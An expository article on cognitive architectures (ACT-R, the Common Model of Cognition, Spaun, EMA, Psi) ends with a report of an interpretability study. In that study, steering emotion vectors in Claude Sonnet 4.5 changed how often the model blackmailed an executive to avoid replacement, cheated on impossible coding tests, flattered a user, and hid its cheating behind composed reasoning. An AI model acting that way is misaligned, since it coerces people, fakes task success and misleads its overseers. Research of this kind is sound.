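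### Tutors in schools

The most widespread use of this research is in teaching. In the 1980s Anderson's group built tutoring programs based on an early version of the theory, and thousands of American schools later used their successors, the Cognitive Tutors.

An algebra tutoring program contains production rules for solving equations, including rules for common mistakes. When a student takes a step, the program looks for a rule that would have produced it. Suppose she has to solve 2(x + 3) = 10 and writes 2x + 3 = 10. That step matches a faulty rule that multiplies only the first term in the brackets, so the program can comment on that mistake. It also estimates how likely the student is to have learned each correct rule, and sets more problems on the rules she is weak on.

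John Pane and colleagues at the RAND Corporation tested the algebra course in a large randomised trial, published in 2014. Theories of the mind are rarely tested this way. The course made no significant difference in a school's first year of using it. In the second year, high-school students who used it scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher than those who did not. This is a useful gain for an ordinary classroom, but the course came with its own textbook and teaching methods, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from the cognitive model.

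### A common model

By the 2010s Soar and ACT-R had grown more alike. Both had separate memories for facts and skills, a cycle of about 50 milliseconds, and numbers that adjusted how they processed symbols. In 2017 John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom, who between them had worked on Soar, ACT-R and Sigma, set out what they thought the field now agreed on. They called it a "standard model of the mind", after the standard model of particle physics. It later became known as the Common Model of Cognition.

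The model has five components: perception, action, working memory, procedural memory and a long-term declarative memory. Most of the others interact through working memory. *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025) lists sixteen further assumptions. For example, much of the processing happens in parallel, but behaviour proceeds one decision at a time, and complex activities such as planning come from many cycles in a row rather than from a planning module.

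The Common Model lists what an architecture for a human-like mind must have and leaves out whatever its proponents do not yet agree on. It is not a program and cannot perform any task. *2017 Symposium*, the web page of a meeting about the model, states that participants would probably dispute parts of it and that something missing from it might still be important. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (2025) would add an agent's reasoning about its own thinking, and other researchers have proposed adding emotion.

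Critics objected from the start. Hinrichs and Forbus (2017), in *Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds*, thought the comparison with physics misleading because the physicists' model makes predictions from symmetry laws, and nothing similar is available for the mind. Researchers also haven't agreed on how finely to divide the mind into parts. Bello and Bringsjord, in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, questioned whether the architectures' convergence was good enough evidence for the project.

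The history of ACT-R supports that doubt. Anderson took his production rules from Newell, and ACT-R's simulated eyes and hands came largely from another architecture, EPIC. Agreement between groups that borrow from one another is weaker evidence than agreement between groups that worked independently. The Common Model needed a test that did not depend on the opinions of people who build architectures.

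### Testing the model on brain scans

Anderson and colleagues had already linked ACT-R's goal and retrieval buffers to two areas of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and its production rules to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Andrea Stocco and colleagues (2021) linked all five components of the Common Model to brain regions and tested whether activity flows between those regions as the model implies.

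The data came from the Human Connectome Project, a large collection of brain scans of healthy young adults. According to Hake, Sibert and Stocco in *Inferring a Cognitive Architecture from Multi-Task Neuroimaging Data*, the project used seven sets of tasks, and the 2021 study analysed six of them for 200 people. It left out the seventh, which serves only to locate the areas that control movement. The six sets cover seven kinds of thinking, including language, mathematics, decision-making and judgements about other people. The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow changes in brain activity by a few seconds.

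Stocco's team used a method called dynamic causal modelling, whose basic equation is

dy/dt = Ay + Cx

Here y is the activity in the five regions, x records the events in the task, and C specifies how those events drive each region. The matrix A holds the strengths of the connections between regions. If a theory of the brain's layout has no connection from one region to another, the corresponding entry in A is zero. Each theory therefore gives a different pattern of zeros, and the software estimates the remaining entries for each person. It then compares how well the patterns account for the scans, with a penalty for complexity.

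*The Structured Mind at Rest* (Sibert, Hake and Stocco, 2022) describes six other patterns over the same five regions that were compared with the Common Model. Three had a single hub that everything else had to pass through, located in the prefrontal cortex (working memory), the basal ganglia (procedural memory) or the temporal lobe (long-term memory). The other three were hierarchies in which activity runs in one direction from perception to action, with procedural memory at an early, middle or late stage. The Common Model fitted best on each set of tasks and on all of them together.

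Sibert and colleagues then repeated the comparison with scans of 168 people who were lying still with no task. The evidence again favoured the Common Model over every rival, by a factor of more than 10²⁵⁰, which they call "overwhelming". The number is so large because the method multiplies the evidence from all the participants. Shared equally among 168 people, a factor of 10²⁵⁰ comes to about 30 each, which is strong but not astronomical. Their second analysis allowed different people to have different layouts. It gave a 96.4% probability that the Common Model was the best description of more people than any rival was. Connection strengths at rest correlated at 0.83 with those during tasks, almost exactly as well as the strengths during different tasks correlated with one another.

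These results are stronger evidence than agreement among architects, but they don't establish that the brain runs the Common Model. Sibert and colleagues describe the Common Model as roughly the prefrontal-hub pattern plus a direct connection between perception and action, so the Common Model's advantage over that pattern is evidence only for the extra connection. The test did not involve production rules, activation equations or 50-millisecond cycles, which are much too fast for this kind of scan to follow. One of the other patterns the Common Model outperformed, with the hub in the basal ganglia, came from Anderson's own work, though Sibert and colleagues caution that it is not an exact version of ACT-R.

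The set of rivals was also small, since five regions allow 20 one-way connections between different regions and so more than a million possible patterns. Hake and colleagues therefore reanalysed the 2021 data using Granger causality, which does not need a list of candidate patterns. This method counts one region as influencing another if the first region's past activity helps to predict the second's better than the second's own past does alone. The resulting pattern matched the Common Model on 22 of 25 possible connections (including each region's effect on itself) and matched all six rivals less closely. It also had two connections that the model lacks, from perception and from action directly into long-term memory, which Hake and colleagues suggest could store experiences for later use. They warn that the pattern varied a good deal between tasks and could change if the analysis included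 more regions.

All three studies used the same collection of scans, and Stocco was an author of each. Some researchers have since used the Common Model as a starting point rather than testing it. *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI*, a study of Parkinson's disease, assumed that the brain follows the model's layout and estimated connections within it. The paper acknowledges that such estimates depend on the assumed layout.

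### How much a good fit proves

In 2000 Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler attacked the standard way of supporting theories in psychology, which is to show that a model's output lies close to the data. They argued that a good fit means little unless readers also know what the model could not have fitted. A theory that could fit any plausible result gains no support when one of them occurs. Readers also need to know how precisely the data were measured, and whether the results the theory rules out were ever likely.

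A modeller who is free to move the retrieval threshold in ACT-R's memory equations can fit very different results. *Activation of Chunks and Base-Level Learning* (2020), a set of notes on ACT-R's tutorial, recommends a decay rate of 0.5 for most tasks, and its example sets the noise to 0.5 and the threshold to −2. With those values, the equations predict that a person would remember the name from the earlier example 92% of the time. Raising the threshold to 0 and changing nothing else lowers that to 17%.

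This freedom has limits. The same threshold has to fit every delay and every amount of practice in an experiment, so a modeller with 20 measurements and three adjustable numbers can still fail to fit the data. Many of ACT-R's constants, such as the 50-millisecond cycle, stay the same across tasks. In the two-task experiment, each task needed only one rule, so a collision could have delayed a response by at most about 50 milliseconds. A slowdown of 200 milliseconds would have been evidence against the model.

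The defence works only as long as the constants stay the same. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013), a tutorial from outside the community, criticises the theory because important parts of it, such as the decay rate, vary from one publication to another without explanation. Pavlik and Anderson had a good reason for their new decay rule, but every such repair makes the theory harder to refute. Simon's equation for short-term memory was easier to refute because it had no adjustable constants.

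Anderson himself had raised a deeper problem in 1978, when psychologists were arguing about whether people store mental images as something like pictures or something like descriptions. He argued that behaviour alone could not settle the question, because a theorist can always combine either kind of representation with processes that predict the same behaviour. For example, if people take longer to recognise a shape the further it has been turned, they may be rotating a mental picture or updating a description in small steps. Both theories predict the same delays.

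The two-task experiment has the same weakness. In EPIC any number of rules can act at once, so it too predicts that practised people will do both tasks with almost no delay. The same response times therefore fit both the assumption that rules act one at a time and the opposite assumption that many can act at once. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs tasks whose rules are ready to act at the same moment. Even perfect predictions would not show that the mechanism is right, since Centaur, a language model trained on the results of psychology experiments, predicts people's choices without a designed cognitive architecture.

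Anderson's side replied mainly with rational analysis and brain scans, each of which narrows the choice of theory without settling it. Rational analysis can explain why memory should favour recent and frequent facts, but many mechanisms could produce that preference. Brain scans provide a second kind of evidence that a rival theory has to match, but so far they have mostly constrained which regions communicate, not what those regions compute.

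A good fit is even weaker evidence of capability. Salvucci's rules are sufficient for simulated driving but, like those of Soar's simulated pilots, are of little use for anything else. *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings* (2026) calls ACT-R arguably the most successful cognitive architecture, but objects that its procedural knowledge is not what people usually mean by knowing how to ride a bicycle. A child learns to ride by practising, before she could state any rule, whereas ACT-R mostly compiles its skills from facts and rules it already has. It can learn by trial which rules work best, but someone has to supply the initial rules.

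## Spaun: a model of the mind built from simulated neurons

Soar and ACT-R work with symbols, so they can easily record that the dog chased the cat. A rule puts "dog" in a slot for the chaser and "cat" in a slot for the chased. Brains have no labelled slots. If one group of neurons fires for "dog", another for "cat" and a third for "chased", the same three groups fire when the cat chases the dog. The binding problem is the problem of explaining how neurons keep track of who did what.

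The brain could not solve this problem by using a separate neuron for every possible thought. A person who knows 10,000 nouns and 1,000 verbs can understand 100 billion sentences of the form "the dog chased the cat", but a human brain has only about 86 billion neurons. She can also understand a sentence the first time she hears it, before her brain could have assigned a neuron to it.

### Semantic pointers

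Chris Eliasmith, a theoretical neuroscientist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposed that the brain represents concepts and perceptions as "semantic pointers", which are vectors (lists of numbers) that hold information in compressed form. For example, his model in *How to build a brain* (Eliasmith, 2023) reduces a picture of a digit from 784 pixels to 50 numbers. The vectors are called semantic because similar pictures produce similar vectors, and pointers because, like pointers in computing, they stand in for something larger and are easier to store and pass around.

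To bind two vectors, Eliasmith uses circular convolution, a kind of multiplication that Tony Plate had proposed for this purpose in the 1990s. The result is a third vector of the same length. If a and b have four numbers each, the first number of the result is

a₁b₁ + a₂b₄ + a₃b₃ + a₄b₂

The other three follow the same pattern, with each b moving on by one place every time. Suppose the vectors for the two animals and the two roles are

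- DOG = (2, 1, 0, 0)
- CAT = (0, 1, 0, 2)
- CHASER = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5)
- CHASED = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5)

Binding CHASER to DOG gives (0.5, 1.5, 1.5, −0.5), and binding CHASED to CAT gives (1.5, −0.5, 1.5, 0.5). Their sum, (2, 1, 3, 0), represents the dog chasing the cat. If the cat chases the dog, the sum is (2, 3, −1, 2), so the two thoughts now have different vectors.

To find out who did the chasing, the system reverses the binding. It keeps the first number of CHASER, puts the other three in reverse order, and convolves the result, (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with the stored sum. This gives (3, 1, 2, 0), which resembles DOG but contains leftovers from the other pair. A clean-up step then compares this answer with every concept in the system's vocabulary by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the products. DOG scores 7 and CAT scores 1, so the system replaces the noisy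 answer with DOG. The same procedure for CHASED gives (0, 3, 1, 2), which scores 7 for CAT and 3 for DOG.

These four-number vectors work because they happen to suit one another. With random vectors, the reversal is only approximate even for a single pair, and the vectors must be longer to keep the errors small. Two random vectors of n numbers typically overlap by about 1/√n of a perfect match, which is 50% for four numbers and about 4% for 500. Each extra pair adds noise, so a system that stores a list this way makes more mistakes as the list gets longer.

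### From vectors to neurons

Eliasmith and Charles Anderson had already worked out how to make neurons carry vectors, in a theory called the Neural Engineering Framework. *Nengo*, a paper about the group's simulation software, describes the method as "non-linear encoding and linear decoding". Each simulated neuron has a preferred direction and fires faster the more closely the vector points that way. A weighted sum of the neurons' activity recovers the vector:

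x̂ = Σ aᵢdᵢ

Here aᵢ is the activity of one neuron and dᵢ is its fixed set of weights. With different weights, the next group of neurons receives a function of the vector, such as its convolution with another vector, instead of the vector itself. The software calculates the weights and turns them into connection strengths. Eliasmith compares the framework to a compiler, since a researcher can describe a process in terms of vectors and get a network of neurons that approximates it.

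### Eight tasks with one network

In *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain*, Eliasmith and six colleagues (2012) combined these ideas in Spaun (Semantic Pointer Architecture Unified Network), a network of 2.5 million simulated neurons. Spaun receives images of 28 by 28 pixels through one fixed eye and writes its answers with one simulated arm. The letter A followed by a number specifies which of eight tasks it should do, and nobody changes the network between tasks.

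| Task | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Draw a digit in the style shown | Keeps features of the original handwriting |
| Recognition | Write the digit shown | 94% correct (people: about 98%) |
| Learning from reward | Find the best of three options as the odds change | Adjusts its choices |
| List memory | Write back a list of digits | 17 of 22 human averages fall within the model's 95% confidence intervals |
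| Counting | Start at 3 and count on 5 | Matches human reaction times |
| Question answering | Give the second digit in a list | Yields a new prediction about human behaviour |
| Rapid variable creation | 0074 → 74, 0024 → 24, 0014 → ? | Solves it, which no earlier neural architecture had done |
| Fluid reasoning | 1 2 3; 5 6 7; 3 4 ? | 88% correct (people: 89%) |

In the list task, suppose the third digit is a 2. Spaun's visual system compresses the image, and another part of the network maps the result to the concept TWO. Spaun binds TWO to a vector for third position and adds the result to working memory. When a question mark appears, it unbinds the digit at each position in turn, converts it to a motor command and moves the arm. Its recall, like people's, is better for the beginning and end of a list than for the middle.

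A model of the basal ganglia controls these steps by comparing the possible actions and opening or closing routes between other parts of the network. This lets a digit flow into memory at one moment and out to the arm at another. ACT-R also links its production rules to the basal ganglia.

The fluid reasoning task imitates Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a pattern of shapes. Spaun works out a vector for the change from one item to the next and applies it to the last item to get the answer. It can do this for a new pattern without changing any of its connections.

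Some of Spaun's scores are only loosely comparable with the human ones. The human figure for recognition comes from a study that used a different collection of handwritten digits. The human figure for reasoning covers only the five of Raven's 36 matrices that need just this kind of induction, and Spaun's score includes an adjustment to make the two comparable. The timing results are more persuasive, because they depend on four constants that Eliasmith's team took from measurements of real neurons instead of adjusting them to fit behaviour. These constants describe how long the effects of different neurotransmitters last.

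Eliasmith says the main purpose was to find one set of mechanisms that could do all eight tasks. Spaun is good evidence that neurons can implement a cognitive architecture with working memory, structured thoughts and a way of selecting actions. It is weaker evidence that the brain does it this way, for the same reason that a good fit does not prove ACT-R correct.

### What the designers supplied

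Spaun learned very little of this by itself. Its designers chose the parts, the connections between them and the procedure for each task. They calculated the connection strengths with optimisation methods before running the model, although they argue that a more biologically realistic learning rule could have found them. While Spaun runs, its connections change only in the task with rewards, where it learns which option brings the most reward. This learning does not harm its performance on the other tasks, which is a modest success because learning a new skill can easily disrupt old ones in a neural network.

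Spaun cannot learn a completely new task, and it has few concepts beyond the digits 0 to 9. It also explains almost nothing about how such a network could develop from birth. Some researchers think that most of the brain learns from scratch. If they are right, Spaun leaves out the most important part.

*Spaun 2.0* (Choo, 2018) describes a successor with about 6.6 million neurons that performs 12 tasks. It can process colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, adapt its arm to unfamiliar forces and follow general instructions. In one of Eliasmith's demonstrations, Spaun 2.0 remembers a list of digits, adds three to each, and answers questions about the new list. Another instruction might be to write a 2 when it sees a police car. This is more flexible than choosing from a fixed set of tasks, but Spaun 2.0 can only combine operations its designers provided. Eliasmith says there is still "a very very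 long way to go".

### Could a model like Spaun grow into a mind?

A human brain has about 34,000 times as many neurons as the original Spaun and 13,000 times as many as Spaun 2.0, so simulating a whole brain would be slow. Mundy, in *Real time Spaun on SpiNNaker*, reports that the original model needed 2.5 hours on a large computing cluster to simulate one second, which is 9,000 times slower than real time. Better software and hardware have since shortened this. *Automatic Optimization of the Computation Graph in the Nengo Neural Network Simulator* reports that a single graphics chip took 66 seconds to simulate one second of a version with almost 4 million neurons. At the same speed per neuron, that chip would take more than two weeks to simulate one second of a whole brain. Mundy found ways to run Spaun in real time on SpiNNaker, a computer designed for simulating neurons.

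Other researchers had already simulated far more neurons than Spaun has. Eliasmith mentions one simulation of a billion neurons and another of 100 billion, which is more than a human brain contains. Neither had been shown to produce a variety of specific behaviours, as Spaun does with a tiny fraction of the neurons. Spaun 2.0's new abilities came from hand-designed components, and the extra neurons were there to run them. More neurons could give Spaun longer vectors and a larger vocabulary, but not a way to learn new tasks.

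But simulating every neuron may not be necessary. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many basic arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s) a computer would need to perform the brain's tasks by any method. He estimated this in four ways. One multiplies the number of signals that cross the connections between neurons each second, about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, by 1 to 100 operations per signal. This gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith found plausible. The other three use the computing needed to imitate small parts of the brain, the physical limits set by its energy supply, and the rate at which its parts communicate.

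Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in AI. This is twice Carlsmith's central figure but a fiftieth of the top of his range. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips could in principle reach 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is 2,000 times the top of the range and a fifth of 10²¹.

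These numbers are very uncertain. The range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ spans a factor of 10,000, and Carlsmith calls his estimates back-of-the-envelope. He is not a neuroscientist, and although he consulted more than 30 experts, he did not seek a representative sample. His estimates also assume that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough, and these requirements are often harder to meet than processing speed. Eugene Izhikevich, for example, could not store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths for his brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the anatomy at every step.

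Even a correct estimate would describe only the hardware. In 2020, Japan's Fugaku supercomputer could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, more than the top of Carlsmith's range, but nobody had a program that would make it as capable as a person. A computer also needs the right algorithm and whatever knowledge that algorithm uses.

Hardware can help indirectly, because training can turn computing power and data into software that nobody knows how to write by hand. But training takes far more computation than running the finished system. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. A machine fast enough to run a human-level system could therefore be much too slow to train one. Developers would also need suitable training data and a learning method that could produce the abilities they want.

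### Planning with a cognitive map

Researchers can also borrow one mechanism from the brain without building a large model of it. Lin, Yang and colleagues, including Wolfgang Maass of Graz University of Technology, did this for planning in *Neural sampling from cognitive maps enables goal-directed imagination and planning* (2026). A cognitive map represents situations as points in a space, so that the direction from one point to another indicates which actions might lead there. Rats appear to use such maps to navigate, and there is evidence that people also use them for abstract problems.

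The planner explores at random and learns what change each action makes and, in reverse, which action produces a given change. It then plans with two equations:

u = W(s* − ŝ)

ŝ′ = ŝ + Va

Here s* is the goal, ŝ is the imagined current state, and W turns the difference between them into a score u for each action. The planner adds random noise, rules out impossible actions and picks the one with the highest score. V gives the change that the chosen action, a, should produce, which leads to the next imagined state, ŝ′. The planner repeats these steps until the imagined state reaches the goal, without acting in the real world.

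If the goal is three steps to the right and one step up, moving right scores 3 and moving up scores 1, so the planner will probably move right. After two moves right, the scores are equal and noise determines the next move. Repeated runs therefore produce different routes, and the planner can choose between them. If the goal changes, the scores change too, without further training.

Lin and colleagues tested this approach on three kinds of problem. In two-dimensional navigation, the planner simulated routes through a quarter of the space that it had never visited. It also simulated detours around new barriers when they added a force that repelled it from obstacles. The routes resembled those that other researchers had decoded from rats' brains.

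The second problem was to find short paths through random networks. In networks with 32 points, the planner found paths close to the shortest possible, and its results got slightly worse as the networks grew to 160 points. Three conventional search algorithms always found the shortest paths, but they examined many more points and had to search again whenever the start or goal changed.

In the third problem, the planner had to break a silhouette into building blocks, which is hard because removing the wrong block can make the rest impossible to solve. After training on five-block silhouettes, it solved nearly all new eight-block ones. It clearly outperformed a reinforcement learning system and another planning method when each could make fewer than 20 attempts. It could also take one silhouette apart and build another without retraining.

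The planner's success with larger silhouettes in this last test is partly a result of its designers' choices. They represented each silhouette directly as a grid of pixels instead of having the planner learn a representation, and told it at every step which blocks would fit. They also built in a preference for removing parts that stick out, which leaves fewer ways to go wrong. For the rebuilding task, they instructed it to remove as many blocks as it could before adding any.

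Lin and colleagues argue that flexible planning does not require deep neural networks or language models and could run on small devices that use little energy. Their results support this for small problems with a suitable map, but they measured how many states the planner examined and how long it took, not how much energy it used. Maass says the work is still at "a relatively early stage", according to The Brighter Side of News' *Brain-inspired AI model adapts and plans without massive data centers*.

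A sense of direction can also mislead the planner. If a U-shaped wall stands between it and its goal, it must first move away from the goal to get out. More noise can help the planner escape but makes its behaviour less stable. Lin and colleagues suggest that future versions could use several maps at different levels of abstraction. They also suggest using rules and memories of earlier solutions, both of which Soar already has.

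## EMA and Psi: emotion as part of the architecture

Lin and colleagues' planner pursues one goal at a time, and a person gives it that goal. People have several goals at once and seldom enough time for all of them. In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser objected that programs that simulated thinking lacked these multiple motives and emotion. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, accepted both criticisms and tried to address them with ordinary computing mechanisms.

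In Simon's view, a system that does one thing at a time doesn't need emotion to manage its goals. It can put them in a queue, but it needs rules for when to stop working on each one. Simon's four rules were to stop when the system has reached the goal, the result is good enough, the time has run out ("impatience"), or a set of methods has failed ("discouragement"). These rules also determine how much effort the system puts into a problem before it settles for an answer.

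The queue fails when something can't wait. A driver who is planning dinner has to stop planning and brake if there is a child in the road. So the system also needs a process that monitors for anything urgent during the main task, and a way to set that task aside. Simon named three kinds of trigger: sudden events, bodily needs such as hunger, and alarming thoughts from memory. He argued that this interrupt mechanism has the properties people usually ascribe to emotion. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) later developed a related theory, in which emotions accompany interruptions and conflicts among goals.

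### How EMA appraises an event

An interrupt mechanism has to distinguish events that matter from events that don't. Appraisal theories of emotion describe how people might do this. They hold that an emotion comes from evaluating an event against one's goals, so the same election result can delight one voter and depress another. Marsella and Gratch (2009) turned one such theory into EMA (short for "Emotion and Adaptation"), a program that runs on Soar and is used, among other things, to control virtual humans in training simulations.

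EMA's working memory represents what has happened, what is true now and what may happen next, with probabilities and utilities attached. The program appraises every item that bears on a goal by calculating how desirable, likely and expected it is, who deserves the credit or blame for it, and whether the agent or anything else could change it. Combinations of these variables correspond to emotions.

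| Appraisal of the event | Emotion |
|---|---|
| Unexpected | Surprise |
| Good but uncertain | Hope |
| Good and certain | Joy |
| Bad but uncertain | Fear |
| Bad and certain | Sadness |
| Bad, caused by someone else, and controllable | Anger |
| Bad for someone else and caused by oneself | Guilt |

The intensity of a threat depends on its likelihood multiplied by the utility of the goal it threatens.

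Marsella and Gratch illustrate the program with an accident in their laboratory. They were filming actors for a study of gestures when a pigeon flew in through the window. Within 2.6 seconds, an actor holding an umbrella looked startled, backed away, raised the umbrella as if to hit the bird, lowered it again, and moved forward to help. Marsella and Gratch wrote a description of the scene, and EMA produced a similar sequence from it.

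They leave out most of the arithmetic. Suppose that injury has a utility of −1 for the actor, that she sees a 50% chance of it, and that swinging the umbrella has an 80% chance of stopping the bird.

| Moment | Chance of injury | Can she stop it? | Emotion | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bird is too close for her to swing | 0.5 | No | Fear | 0.5 |
| She has stepped back far enough to swing | 0.5 | Yes | Anger | 0.5 |
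| She has decided to swing | 0.1 | Yes | Anger | 0.1 |
| The bird is stuck in another actor's hair | 0 | No need | None | 0 |

Between the first two rows the danger stays the same, and her new control over it turns fear into anger.

Theorists disagree about why such reactions unfold in this order. Klaus Scherer proposed that the mind makes appraisals in a fixed sequence, starting with whether the event is relevant. Craig Smith and Leslie Kirby proposed a fast kind of appraisal based on memory and a slow kind based on reasoning. Marsella and Gratch argue that appraisal is always fast and that any delay comes from the perception and reasoning that feed it. On their account, the actor became afraid only once she had worked out that the bird might hurt her. All three theories can fit the video. Marsella and Gratch acknowledge that models with several interacting processes are hard to refute,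 and their main argument for EMA is that it is simpler.

### Coping with the result

The strongest recent appraisal determines how EMA copes. If the agent has some control over the event, it prefers to act, plan or look for more information. If it has little control, it may run away, give up the goal or change its beliefs or priorities. "Wishful thinking" lowers the estimated chance of a bad outcome, and "distancing" lowers the importance of the threatened goal. In the pigeon example, lowering the estimated chance of injury from 0.5 to 0.2 would reduce the actor's fear from 0.5 to 0.2 without changing the actual danger.

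EMA also has a mood, which sums up its current appraisals and changes slowly. Mood adds to the intensity of each new appraisal of the same type, so if an event gives equal cause for hope and fear, an agent that is already fearful will respond to the fear.

With wishful thinking, the goal of matching human behaviour conflicts with the goal of matching human capability. People engage in it, so a model of people should too, but a builder who wants only capability has a less obvious reason to include it. Dropping a hopeless goal saves effort, but an agent that underestimates a danger because it feels helpless may fail to notice when an escape route opens.

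*Evaluating a Computational Model of Emotion* (Gratch and Marsella, 2005) used a standard clinical questionnaire about emotion and coping to compare EMA's responses with those of people who imagined themselves in stressful situations that developed slowly. An account of this work, *Evaluating the modeling and use of emotion in virtual humans*, says the model "did quite well". The results also led Marsella and Gratch to add control to the conditions for anger. The rule that turns fear into anger in the example is therefore partly a response to these data, and testing it requires new data. Another weakness is that people who imagine a situation may report how they think emotions work instead of how they would react.

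The pigeon example showed other gaps in EMA. The model predicted anger when the bird was hurt, because the event was bad, the actor had not caused it and she could do something about it, but the real actor seemed concerned for the bird. Marsella and Gratch had also entered the duration of each action by hand and written a special rule to infer that the bird might attack. They describe the example as an illustration and say it is no substitute for experiments.

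### Needs and settings in Psi

In EMA, whoever describes the situation supplies the agent's goals. Dietrich Dörner, a psychologist at the University of Bamberg in Germany, started instead with the needs from which goals arise. His Psi theory gives an agent needs for things such as energy, water and freedom from damage, as well as for company, certainty (being able to predict events) and competence (being able to influence them). Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist, later developed an architecture called MicroPsi from the theory.

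In Psi, a need works like a leaking tank. As the level falls below its target, the agent feels a growing "urge" to refill it. To choose between urges, the agent roughly multiplies the strength of each by its chance of satisfying it. Suppose the agent is on its way to water, with an urge of 0.6 and a 50% chance of success, for a score of 0.30. Its urge for food is 0.7 with the same chance, for a score of 0.35. If the agent always followed the higher score, it might turn back and forth and reach neither. Psi therefore adds a bonus, called the selection threshold, to the current motive's score. With a bonus of 0.1, water scores 0.40 and the agent keeps going. It turns towards food only when its urge for food passes 0.8.

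An agent with plenty of food and water might still explore because it also needs certainty and competence. These needs give it a reason to learn even when no one has given it a task. A "cost module" plays a comparable role in Yann LeCun's proposed architecture. The choice of needs shapes what the agent will pursue, so it matters for safety as well as psychology.

The selection threshold is one of several settings that affect the whole system. Another is arousal, which rises when needs are urgent. High arousal makes the agent more ready to act and lowers its "resolution level", so it examines fewer details and makes shorter plans. In Psi, an emotion is largely a pattern of such settings. Anger, for example, combines high arousal, a low resolution level and a high selection threshold, which make the agent quick, careless and hard to distract.

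The two theories therefore explain the frightened actor differently. In EMA, fear is attached to one item in working memory, the possible injury, and prompts her to back away. In Psi, the threat changes how she perceives, remembers and plans in general. Psi explains more directly why a frightened person also makes hasty decisions about unrelated matters, which EMA can reproduce only partly, through mood. But Psi's modellers must choose many numbers, including how fast each tank leaks and how strongly each setting responds, so a good fit to one person's behaviour would be weak evidence for the theory.

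### Emotion in Soar and the Common Model

Robert Marinier, John Laird and Richard Lewis built appraisals into Soar, and in 2008 Marinier and Laird used them to reward an agent as it learned its way through a simple maze. An ordinary reinforcement learner in such a task gets a reward only when it reaches the exit, so it learns little from its early attempts. Marinier and Laird's agent also generated rewards along the way from its own appraisals, such as whether a step had brought it closer to its goal. It learned faster than an agent rewarded only at the end.

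Much of this advantage could come from frequent rewards that point towards the goal, whether or not they are called emotional. The agent also had to be able to judge its progress, which an ordinary learner in a maze can't do. The experiment is good evidence that appraisals can help a system learn, but it doesn't distinguish the effect of emotion from the effect of extra guidance towards the goal.

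*A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 2024) cites this work as one example of how emotion could change how another part of the mind works. The paper proposes two new modules. A metacognitive assessment module monitors the rest of the system and produces simple appraisals such as surprise and familiarity. An emotion module combines these with more considered appraisals, perceptions and signals from the body, and outputs a short list of numbers for qualities such as how pleasant and how intense the emotion is. These numbers can filter what reaches working memory and alter how the other modules work.

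*System-1 and System-2 realized within the Common Model of Cognition* (2023) gives lower thresholds and more noise as examples of such alterations. In ACT-R, an emotion that changed the retrieval threshold could affect what a person recalls without altering any stored memories. This is close to Psi's idea of emotion as a setting.

*Bridging Generative Networks with the Common Model of Cognition* (West, Eckler and colleagues, 2023) makes a suggestion closer to Simon's. It describes "shadow productions", rules that run inside a module while the central rules handle the main task. A shadow production in the emotion module can monitor for threats and put a warning in working memory, where the central rules can respond to it.

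Researchers have not yet agreed to add emotion to the Common Model. Participants at a 2022 workshop seemed to agree on a basic outline, but when Rosenbloom and colleagues later sent them the fuller proposal, two rounds of emails did not produce a consensus.

### Emotion vectors in language models

Language models have no built-in appraisal module, but predicting what a frightened or angry character will do next may require some representation of fear and anger. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

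The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions and recorded its internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers. For each emotion, they averaged the activity over its stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text. The result was an "emotion vector", a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to one emotion. The vectors responded to more than emotional words, since their activity also changed when a user mentioned taking a painkiller and only the dose was changed from safe to dangerous.

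Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by adding them to the model's activity, or subtracting them, while it was running. In one test, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from its messages that another system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. In another, it had to write a program that added up lists of numbers faster than was possible without cheating. It could pass by using a formula that works only for evenly spaced numbers. The table shows the effect of vectors about 5% as large as the model's typical activity.

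| Change to the model | Blackmailed the executive | Cheated on the program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Added "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Subtracted "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Added "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Subtracted "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail test used an early version of the model, because the final version too readily recognised the scenario as a test. Across seven impossible programming tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% when "desperate" was strongly subtracted to about 70% when it was strongly added.

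Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, while subtracting "nervous" increased it, so the effects did not depend simply on whether an emotion was positive or negative. Positive emotions could also cause problems. When a user claimed that his paintings predicted the future, the unaltered model politely suggested coincidence, but with "loving" added it called his ability "a profound gift". A model with "desperate" added sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed, so a developer who read only the text would have seen no sign of the cause.

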